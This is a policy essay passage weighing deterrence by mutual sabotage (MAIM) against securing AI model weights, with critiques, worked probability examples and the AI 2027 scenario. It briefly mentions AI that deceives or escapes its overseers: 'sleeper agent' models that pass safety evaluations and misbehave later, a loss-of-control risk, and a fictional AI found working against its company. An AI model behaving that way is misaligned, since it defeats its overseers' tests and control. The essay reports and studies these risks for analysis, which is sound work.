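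Hendrycks and Khoja use the distinction to answer critics. They argue that people who worry about sabotage based on poor intelligence, or about sudden breakthroughs that catch a rival off guard, are objecting to the race for superintelligence. Those dangers would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and its measures are meant to reduce them. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames the proposal for the rivalry, but it works only if states would attack a well-protected project. If they would not, leaving a project exposed invites interference that the leader could have avoided.

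The evidence for the prediction is mostly reasoning about what rational governments would want, along with past cases such as Stuxnet. In March 2025 Hendrycks said that the interview described where the world might be later, and that MAIM was probably not yet on China's radar. "Default" therefore means what Hendrycks and colleagues expect once leaders see AI as decisive. One commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* complained that the paper presents what its authors want as inevitable, as though to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. That could help MAIM work, since deterrence depends on what each side expects of the other. It also makes the prediction harder to use as independent evidence that better security would lead to an attack.

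### The "Threat of Sabotage" scenario

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher examine a similar world without recommending it. They describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rate the level of each major risk under each response. These risks include "loss of control", in which AI escapes human control, and "bad lock-in", in which harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

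| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI development, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| The US government races for control of AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

In the last of these, which Barnett and Scher call Threat of Sabotage, countries keep their AI at a low level because they expect rivals to disrupt anything more advanced. This restricts AI development more than MAIM, which is meant mainly to stop bids for dominance and lets much other development continue.

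Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under Threat of Sabotage and only medium if companies carry on roughly as they do now. They see its advantages as slower AI development and less misuse. So even people who take the scenario seriously need not believe that leaving AI projects vulnerable makes war less likely than it is now. These ratings are judgments, though, and Barnett and Scher think that superintelligence built in the near term would probably lead to human extinction. Readers who think that unlikely would give less weight to the benefits of delay.

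Whether the standoff is stable depends, in their analysis, on three things. Countries must be able to see each other's progress, they must be able to disrupt it, and they need enough time to do both. The limit on that time is the breakout time, meaning how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. The condition is roughly

time to detect + time to disable < breakout time

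Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival needs two months to discover a forbidden project and one month to disable it. If the breakout time is six months, the rival has three months to spare. If automated research cut the breakout time to two months, the rival would be too late. Better security could have the same effect, because it slows both detection and disruption. If they took four months and three months, the rival would be too late even with a six-month breakout time.

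Barnett and Scher largely agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that security would have to be strong enough to keep weights from terrorists and other non-state groups but weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. They leave open whether actual security will fall within that range. They also suspect that repeated sabotage could use up the available methods, since victims learn from each attack what to repair.

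Some of Barnett and Scher's remedies are more drastic than any of the measures proposed for maintaining MAIM. Countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They might also have to delete AI systems that could automate research, although it would be hard to verify that no copy remained. Barnett and Scher also suggest an international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines, and they too cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent for protecting deterrence this way.

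Barnett and Scher's main objection to relying on sabotage is that even if it prevented every bid for dominance, a state might still lose control of a superintelligence. The United States and China could trust each other not to seek military supremacy and still rush to build one for economic reasons. Barnett and Scher therefore treat mutual sabotage as, at best, a stage on the way to an agreed halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues later drafted a proposal for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025).

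## Objections to deterrence by mutual sabotage

The advice to stop short of SL5 makes the most sense if the threat of sabotage would deter bids for dominance without starting a war. Many critics of MAIM doubt that the threat would deter such bids, and some expect it to make war more likely. The main critiques appeared between March and August 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered them that September.

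In MIRI's critique, David Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing a red line, and governments must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The state making the threat needs both the means and the will to carry it out. The rival must weigh costs and benefits, and the threatened loss must be greater than what the rival hopes to gain. Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is the red line.

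### Drawing a red line

AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, because the leader can take many small steps toward superintelligence, none large enough to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that a model that writes better software for customers also speeds up AI research, so a limit that covered dangerous research would also cover ordinary products. Developers can't fully predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training.

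AI researchers see the same difficulty. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous research would work. A former researcher at a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another participant said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger of runaway progress.

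Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia can't be sure what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but is probably more careful than if incursions always went unpunished. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks fail, a state can use early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line.

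These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but in both of them the deterred state can easily stay well away from the line. Russia gives up little by keeping its jets out of NATO airspace, whereas an AI company that stayed well clear of automated research would give up one of its main ways of improving its models. It is also hard to say where the recursion begins, because a company can move from today's AI-assisted research to fully autonomous research by removing a few human checks at a time. The critics are right that a government could not use this line to decide when to act, but it could still make the leader more cautious by leaving it unsure when the government would act.

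### Seeing progress and acting in time

A government also has to find out whether its rival has crossed the line. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that this is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms may matter as much and are harder to see. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than American frontier models.

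Arnold, a political scientist, thinks governments could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing project and sabotage a harmless program. Or it might miss a new model design that puts China far ahead. The DeepSeek example only partly supports this second concern, because R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI was already selling. The Americans had failed to notice a rival catching up, which is less dangerous than failing to notice one pulling ahead.

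Abecassis considers the proposed remedy, using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, circular. A government can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line it can't monitor, and it can't monitor the line until it has used threats to obtain inspections. To avoid this problem, it would have to make threats that have no clear link to dangerous AI, which Abecassis likens to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to prefer mutual visibility to an all-out race. That preference gives both governments an equally good reason to want inspections whether or not anyone threatens sabotage.

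A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay who defended MAIM conceded that limited visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter saw no immediate problem, because AI companies have terrible security and there are few frontier data centers. If so, MAIM depends on weaknesses that the companies are trying to fix. Those weaknesses also do little to help the American government monitor China, whose laboratories Arnold expects to be much harder to infiltrate.

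Abecassis also worries that an intelligence recursion could finish before a rival reacted. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months to years in most projections. Barnett and Scher's condition on breakout time would be much easier to meet if the recursion took a year than if it took two months.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that inspections could help states enforce an earlier red line, with a wider margin of safety, in case the recursion is too fast. Abecassis similarly recommends drawing the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centers. Governments could monitor compliance with such a line far more easily, but it would hold back much useful AI, and one attraction of MAIM was that it would let ordinary development continue.

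### What the target stands to lose

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing its AI program. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so a state may feel it has nothing to lose by trying.

Suppose that superintelligence is worth G to a state, that trying to build it costs c, and that rivals will stop the attempt with probability p. If the state loses only c when they succeed, it should try whenever

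(1 − p)G > c

With G = 100 and c = 5, only a chance of sabotage above 0.95 would deter a government from trying. The larger the prize, the closer to certain sabotage has to be, and a government that thought the prize practically unlimited would try even if sabotage were almost certain.

The RAND argument leaves out what a state keeps by staying below the red line. Suppose that the state's ordinary AI industry is worth 40 and that an attack on its data centers would destroy this too. The attempt is then worthwhile only if 140(1 − p) − 5 > 40, so a chance of sabotage above about 0.68 would deter the state. Separating dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would make an attack less harmful, but it would also weaken the threat by raising the threshold back to 0.95.

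A state can strengthen its threat to sabotage a rival's project by adding punishment. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens further harm. In the first example, if the states that stopped the project would also inflict a loss of 100 on the developer's other assets, a chance of about 0.48 of stopping it would be enough to deter the developer. Abecassis expects MAIM to rely increasingly on punishment, because sabotaging a single project could probably only delay it. Strategists often consider punishment less stable than denial and more likely to escalate.

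Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats aimed at the recursion would encourage the state to choose less risky methods, and protecting its project would use up resources it needs for research. They also doubt that any state would press on whatever the consequences if it expected such a strong response.

Most of this reply is about slowing a rival, which is a more modest goal than deterring it. The cost of protection is also a weak deterrent, because developers already have a reason to pay much of it to prevent theft. The RAND argument is stronger for a government that believes its survival depends on superintelligence. MAIM could well deter a government that mainly wants a prosperous AI industry, which has more to lose.

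### Attribution and recovery

Nuclear deterrence requires a state to know who attacked it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an AI-assisted attacker could imitate another country's coding style, making it hard to identify the right government. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by stopping a project, so it needs neither attribution nor retaliation.

They are right about this, and the point also answers some other comparisons with nuclear deterrence. For example, the game model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) implies that deterrence fails in an AI race because the loser could not retaliate, but under MAIM, rivals would act before anyone had won.

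The reply conflicts with the idea that early sabotage can show a rival what the attacker will tolerate, because the attacker can rarely stay hidden and deliver a warning with the same operation. If engineers mistake sabotage for bad luck, their government learns nothing about the attacker's limits. If the government misidentifies the attacker, it may retaliate against the wrong country.

The target can also recover. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can restore a version saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis also cites tabletop exercises in which players act as governments in an AI race. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Abecassis had not seen a game in which cyberattacks or even missile strikes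 halted AI development. A few games are weak evidence, though, because their results depend heavily on what the organizers assume about sabotage.

Physical attacks would have to reach many sites. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja instead emphasize bottlenecks such as the supply of advanced chips, which powerful states could block for months or years.

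Neither side has shown that sabotage could stop AI development for good. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain that it probably couldn't, because better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the hardware a frontier model needs until developers no longer depended on huge data centers. This doesn't refute Hendrycks and Khoja, whose argument requires only a delay of some years, but it means rivals might have to attack repeatedly, with some risk of escalation each time.

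### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the prediction that China would successfully use MAIM against the United States into three claims, each conditional on the ones before it:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

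On the first claim, Delaney expects China to understand the stakes better as AI advances. But even a superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon, and dozens of surviving warheads could deter an attack on China. On the second, governments will go to great lengths to protect their sovereignty, but China would have to fear retaliation. Its long-range missiles seem unable to deliver a strike that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear. On the third, Delaney thinks American voters would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. American leaders might still be unwilling to look weak, or might think China was bluffing, since it has not acted on many of its past "final warnings".

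Multiplying the three figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. They also imply probabilities for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects this, but no attacks cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

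Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But the second claim includes that delay, so the chance of the delay on these figures is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. The last row, in which China has badly damaged American AI projects and the United States has refused to yield, is probably the most dangerous of the four outcomes.

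The definition also leaves out successful deterrence. If China's threats alone persuaded the United States not to race, there would be no attack and the second claim would be false, even though MAIM had worked as intended. Delaney recognizes that the United States might choose not to race if it expected to be attacked and then back down, but the calculation omits this outcome. It therefore estimates only the chance that MAIM would work through force, and MAIM's overall chance of success could be higher.

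Delaney justifies multiplying the probabilities by calling the claims "largely independent", but the calculation doesn't need independence. The probability that three things all happen is always the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both. The multiplication is valid if each 60% takes the earlier claims into account, and Delaney's remarks show why this is difficult. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so it would tend to attack when it thought the United States would yield.

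Suppose China already fears for its power, and there is a 60% chance that the United States would yield if attacked. China reads American intentions fairly well, so it attacks with probability 0.8 if the United States would yield and 0.3 if it would not. The overall chance of attack is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, which matches Delaney's figure. But the United States now yields in 80% of attacks (0.48 / 0.60). The final estimate, that China attacks and the United States yields, rises from 25% to about 34%, and the chance that China attacks and the United States does not yield falls from 17% to about 8%.

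An attack could also harden American opinion. If that cut the chance of surrender to 40%, the final estimate would drop to about 17% and the chance of attacks without surrender would rise to 25%. All three of Delaney's figures are personal judgments, so these alternatives are no less plausible than the original.

If hardening let American projects survive attacks with little delay, the second claim would more often be false, and the United States would have less reason to back down. The estimate would then fall even if China attacked just as often, so a lower estimate would not necessarily mean less risk of war.

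### Whether MAIM adds to the danger

Mazarr thinks MAIM is dangerous as well as ineffective, because it would commit both governments to a standing threat of war under ambiguous conditions. Each would watch the other's AI projects with near paranoia, and Mazarr repeats the three RAND authors' earlier warning about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how such a standoff could end in an attack. A government close to superintelligence expects its rival to strike, so it considers striking first. The rival can anticipate this, which gives it reason to strike even sooner.

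Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries such dangers. This doesn't fully answer the critics, who also claim that MAIM would increase the danger. Answering that claim requires comparing a race with MAIM to the same race without it.

MAIM's clear escalation ladders, inspections and remote data centers should make each act of sabotage less likely to lead to war. But MAIM would encourage states to develop better means of sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja want international norms to become more accepting of their use. They reject the RAND critique's description of the threats as "unilateral and coercive" and argue that the bid for dominance is the real aggression. A government that had publicly promised to sabotage such bids might also act on doubtful evidence, for fear that nobody would believe its next threat if it held back.

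Whether MAIM's benefits outweigh its risks depends on how likely sabotage would be without it. If a rival has a 10% chance of sabotaging the leader without MAIM, and half of such attacks lead to war, the risk of war is 5%. If MAIM raises the chance of sabotage to 30% but only one in five attacks then leads to war, the risk rises to 6%. If the chance of sabotage was already 40% and MAIM raised it to 50%, the same drop in escalation would cut the risk of war from 20% to 10%.

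Hendrycks and Khoja assume something like the second case. They think escalation is unavoidable among rational states that don't cooperate. Mazarr sees little sign of this so far, and says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine either country going to war over apparently harmless work in a nuclear-armed rival's laboratories. They make an exception for a rival that seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if its AI systems were visibly improving themselves.

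On present evidence, the critics have the better case. Promoting MAIM would spread an expectation of sabotage that neither government seems to hold yet. The case for promoting it would be stronger if recursive AI self-improvement were visibly under way and governments started planning attacks anyway. Mazarr thinks such a sudden change is unlikely because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. The July 2026 letter from AI company employees about automated research makes his prediction harder to rely on.

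Two of the three RAND authors have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States to protect its own AI by hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI projects more resilient, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller all reject the idea that safety requires leaving AI projects exposed.

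The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare deterrence with racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. Supporters of racing see the choice between racing and holding back as a prisoner's dilemma. In the philosophers' example, each state gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

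The philosophers reduce the payoff from racing alone to 3, partly because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They also reduce the payoff to 1 if both states race, because of the added risk of catastrophe. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races. Their argument therefore also depends on persuading the rival to hold back, through cooperation or perhaps deterrence.

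Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see deterrence as uncertain in several ways. It works only if all important governments already believe in it, and a single leader who hasn't understood the threat could cause a crisis. It would allow more time to make AI safe, but it might also encourage states to build AI systems that seek power over those states' enemies. It could lead to nuclear escalation, but so could a race to build AI, and they say they can't determine which is more dangerous.

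They share Delaney's worry that if hardening closed off sabotage, states would rely on missiles instead. A government might wrongly conclude that its rival was training its most advanced model at a particular data center, perhaps because the rival had started to hide its work, and fire on the site. This could happen even if hardening shut out only some states, because a state with weaker hackers might see no other way to protect itself. But the danger arises only if a government is already determined to stop its rival's project by force, since otherwise it would have no planned sabotage to replace with missiles.

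## The case for securing the weights anyway

The risk of theft also affects what the leading state does, which the substitution argument leaves out. If the leading state expects its best model to be stolen, it may hurry, sabotage its rival's data centers, or use its advantage before losing it. Tolerating theft would therefore weaken China's incentive to attack but strengthen America's. The second effect is probably larger while the American lead is only a few months, because a lead that short gives Beijing little to fear, but a theft could still provoke Washington. The first effect could become larger if the lead grew to a year or more, or if automated research made each month of lead more valuable.

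### Why the weights are worth protecting

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, answers people who think that no developer can keep its AI from a capable state, or that trying would slow research too much. Brundage concedes that attackers need to succeed only once, that American companies can't require security clearances for everyone because so many of their researchers are foreign citizens, and that no company could accept a measure that halved the pace of its research or drove its researchers to a competitor. Brundage would also leave most algorithmic insights unprotected, since an employee can memorize one and pass it on in a sentence or two.

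Weights are easier to defend because the files are huge and hardly anyone needs to handle them. Even a developer's researchers mostly use a model by sending it requests, so the developer can lock the files away while keeping the model in service. The organizations that vouch for websites' identities do much the same with a few secret keys that billions of people rely on. In Brundage's sketch of success, several people must approve any transfer of weights out of a data center. Equipment at both ends of each cable passes only approved kinds of traffic, perhaps up to a daily limit, and anyone who goes near the chips is observed.

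The aim is to make stealing a model cost more than training one. RAND's SL5 should stop operations costing up to roughly a billion dollars, which is about what Stuxnet reportedly cost. Brundage expected training runs to cost more than that soon, if they didn't already. At that point, a state could spend a billion dollars on a single theft and still save money. RAND's 2024 study, which Brundage cites for the technical details, also concentrates on the weights.

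Companies may not be able to pay for this alone. Brundage wants governments to help fund confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while chips process it but does not yet work well for the largest models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, says intelligence agencies should warn developers about operations against them, in classified briefings where necessary, and the president should put one federal agency in charge of supporting the industry's security. It also warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about unreleased American models than American leaders do.

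These are reasons to value the weights and to think that a developer can protect them. Someone could accept all of these reasons and still fear that protecting the weights would lead to war.

### Whether theft speeds up the race

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a close race makes AI less safe. If Chinese models are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release new models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The essay is about chip controls and distillation, but stolen weights would keep the race close in the same way. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, but Brundage makes a similar argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues,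 2025), a collection of papers by specialists. He argues that rivalry already leads AI companies to neglect safety and security.

Chinese companies do their own research, and a stolen model could speed it up. The argument depends on this. If China relied entirely on copying, the United States could pause for as long as it liked, because there would be nothing new to steal. Suppose instead that a Chinese company would need six months to develop a better model by itself. If stolen AI tripled its pace, it would need only two, and the United States could not pause for longer than that without losing the lead.

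A leading developer that shut out every Chinese spy would still face American competitors, which restrict its freedom at least as much. According to Brundage, no company is more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor. Better security therefore creates time for safety work only if the American companies agree to use the time that way, or if the government makes them.

Jordan predicts the opposite, that theft discourages racing because it makes winning less valuable. That prediction fits a world where thieves take every model as soon as it exists. If the theft comes some months later, the leader still has a temporary advantage but has to use it quickly, which rewards haste and gives the leader a motive to attack.

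### The victim's reasons to attack

A government can't recover stolen weights, since the thief can make any number of copies, but it can attack the data centers where the thief would run them. A leading state that learned of a theft, or expected one, might therefore try to disable its rival's chips. It might also rush a new model into military use while no other state had it.

Theft also makes it harder to judge a rival's strength. Sarah Kreps, in Kreps and colleagues, sees the main danger as a long period when states are unsure of each other's AI capabilities and could miscalculate. A government will underestimate its rival if it has missed a theft, and may prepare for a much stronger opponent than it faces if it wrongly suspects a theft.

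History gives only weak support to the idea that a victim of theft would respond with force. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management. The Cipher Brief cites an FBI estimate that Chinese corporate espionage and theft of intellectual property cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. Washington has responded to Chinese spying with prosecutions, sanctions and protests. Losing a model that could automate AI research would be far more serious than any of these thefts, but even then covert sabotage seems a more likely response than a missile strike.

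If the United States could cope with whatever a thief did with a stolen model, it would have less reason to respond with force. Frelinger and Mueller want the country to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advises the United States to prepare to steal AGI if China builds it first. The same list of recommendations includes an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building it. This fits poorly with the view that theft works as insurance and that a state hoping to steal the technology later has less need to stop its rival now.

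### What access lets an intruder do

Someone with an administrator's account on the servers that hold a model's weights could steal the files or sabotage the model by replacing them, and so could a bribed engineer. Weak security therefore makes both theft and sabotage easier, and improving it may protect a developer against both. In the formula for when an attack is worthwhile, better security lowers the chance of success, which offsets some of the extra motive of a rival that can't steal the weights.

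Sabotage can be hard to detect. The Cipher Brief describes experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed safety evaluations but misbehaved later. It warns that China could use such techniques against AI intended for American infrastructure or defense.

Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, argues more broadly that a state can avert attacks by making them look unlikely to succeed. It can harden its AI facilities, hide them, or make them able to recover quickly. Here the leading project practices deterrence by denial, whereas under MAIM its rivals do.

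Only some defenses against theft also protect against sabotage. Of Brundage's measures, close supervision of the chips would hinder both thieves and saboteurs. A daily limit on outgoing data would stop only thieves, and a guarded vault for the finished weights would not protect the training data. To protect against both threats, a company would have to control access as carefully as it controls outgoing data.

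A state that steals a model also has a reason to leave the project undamaged, because it may want to steal the next one too. Weak security invites sabotage mainly from states that would gain more from the project's failure than from a copy of its model. Russia is closer to that position than China because it has few chips to run a stolen model.

### Copies in more hands

Stolen weights may spread beyond the first thief. Banerjee suggests that another country might pay more than $100 million for stolen frontier weights, though probably only if it was trying to build AGI itself. The weights could also be stolen from the thief. If five holders of a model each independently have a 5% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The Cipher Brief adds that Chinese companies could distill a stolen model into smaller and cheaper ones,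 which would also be easier to pass on.

A stolen model could create new reasons for attack. If it seemed likely to reach terrorists, whom threats of retaliation might not deter, the United States might strike to stop it from spreading.

But a state that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it to itself. Banerjee thinks a government is unlikely to publish stolen weights, because revealing the theft would harm its diplomatic relations. The developer could identify its model, for instance by training it to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. Publishing the weights of a released model would add little danger, since open models catch up within months. Publishing an unreleased model that could help design biological weapons would add more.

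### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario that traces the consequences of a theft in detail. Its five writers set out their best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The governments in it still do what the writers found plausible, so the scenario can illustrate these arguments but can't confirm them.

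In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain leads China's DeepCent by about six months in mid-2026 and has reached SL3. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders can take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it. They wait, and in February 2027 they order the theft of Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

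The thieves use an insider's administrator credentials to copy about 4% of the model from each of roughly 25 servers. The operation takes less than two hours. An AI that monitors network traffic detects the transfer too late to stop it.

The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation for the theft. The cyberattacks do little immediate damage because China has put 40% of its AI computing power in a complex with no outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. Up to this point the story supports hardening, because a theft leads the victim to attack and the attack fails against a well-protected target.

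The events of the following months fit the critics' argument better. The US government imposes security clearances at OpenBrain, and by August 2027 wiretaps have caught the last Chinese spy. China is two months behind. AI multiplies the pace of Chinese research by 10, compared with 25 for the Americans, and China expects the gap to grow. Chinese doves suggest trying again to steal the weights, perhaps by breaking into a data center. Hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. The Pentagon prepares a plan for strikes on Chinese data centers. China is also interested in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

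China's leaders consider these options even though the theft succeeded. DeepCent has the stolen model but only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so it works at half OpenBrain's pace. In this story, stealing one model does not keep China from falling behind, and a more tolerant American policy would have relieved China's fear only if the spies had kept stealing newer models.

The short lead also discourages caution. In *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that its newest AI is working against the company, the argument for carrying on is that DeepCent is just two months behind. In the slowdown ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. When China later falls three months behind and offers large concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders reply, "Why stop when we are winning?" Anthropic's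 hope that a lead would make room for safety therefore depends on the leading company wanting to use it that way.

Events have moved more slowly than the story. In November 2025 the writers added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates had always been somewhat later. They have since moved their forecasts both earlier and later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a developer would value more than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, found that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as predicted. If the whole timetable slowed to that pace, the theft of Agent-2 would fall between spring and late 2027.

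China again steals Agent-2 in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario that Steven Veld wrote in January 2026 for the blog of the writers' group, AI Futures Project. The original story's security forecast has held up fairly well. It put the leading developer at SL3 by mid-2026, and the *Financial Times* report put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level in December.

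### The fear of a lasting lead

Critics of hardening reply that its supporters are trying to create what a rival fears, a lead it can't erode. Anthropic's essay partly supports this criticism. In its preferred future, American AI in 2028 is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the gap is widening, so China doesn't get comparable systems until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects this advantage to deter aggression and to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It calls such a lead a prerequisite for getting favorable terms from authoritarian states.

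In Fearon's theory, a declining state fights because it expects the stronger side to demand such terms. Anthropic may be right that an overwhelming lead would deter China once the United States had it, but the danger would come before then, while China could still act and saw its position getting worse. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who, after the company released its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, compared China to a side still sharpening swords while its opponent mounts a Gatling gun.

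Secure weights alone would not produce a lead of that size. China would still have its own researchers, open models, distillation and whatever its spies learned about American methods, most of which Brundage would leave unprotected. The lead Anthropic describes comes from chip controls and stopping distillation. But if those policies succeeded, stolen weights might be China's last quick way to keep up, and blocking that too would alarm China more than it would today.

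Whether securing the weights frightens a rival into attacking depends on three lengths of time: the leader's lead if theft is possible, its lead if theft is impossible, and the time it needs to turn better AI into power that the rival can't resist. Securing the weights creates a new danger of domination only when the time needed for dominance is longer than the lead with theft but shorter than the lead without it. The figures below are invented.

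| Lead with theft | Lead without theft | Time needed for dominance | Effect of hardening on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 months | 12 months | Safe either way |
| 4 months | 18 months | 12 months | Loses the protection that theft gave it |
| 14 months | 18 months | 12 months | In danger either way |
| 2 months | 5 months | 3 months | Loses the protection that theft gave it |

Supporters of hardening are right in the first case, which is closest to China's current lag of several months. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by most assessments China either already has models with the most advanced cyber capabilities or will develop them in slightly less than a year.

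The lead may not last, either. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that countries should not sacrifice safety rules for short-lived advantages. The same evidence suggests that a rival could recover from a setback without going to war. It is less reassuring about the future, because China narrowed the gap with access to American models, and Washington is now trying to cut off that access.

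CNAS gives another reason to think dominance would take time. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength, which might sometimes prove unworkable. James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power at all. If he is right, a nuclear-armed rival would remain in the first case even with a long lag.

The third case resembles *AI 2027*, where a shortage of chips leaves China in danger even after it steals successfully. Tolerating theft in that case would provoke the victim without making the thief secure. The critics are right in the second and fourth cases, where the rival depends on regular theft to stay out of danger.

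However, Beijing would act on its own estimates of all three times. Mueller stresses that if a state's leaders believed a rival was about to become capable of a disarming strike, they might attack to prevent it, even if such a strike was technically impossible. Neither government knows how long dominance would take to achieve, and American talk of an insurmountable lead could persuade Beijing that it would not take long.

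The first and fourth cases have the same leads and differ only in the time dominance takes, which falls from twelve months to three. Automated research might bring that kind of change. Hardening that causes little alarm now could therefore cause a great deal once AI systems are designing their successors, even if China falls no further behind. This favors securing the weights early rather than waiting until full automation, which is when Google DeepMind has planned to do it.

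## The case for pairing security with agreed transparency

Better security for the weights also leaves a rival knowing less about what the leading project is doing. Supporters of a middle position would secure the weights but agree to give the rival selected information, replacing some of what its spies used to find out. CNAS recommends a version of both measures. It wants Washington to make sure that American technology does not help China's AI development, and to open diplomatic channels with Beijing to discuss the possible arrival of AGI.

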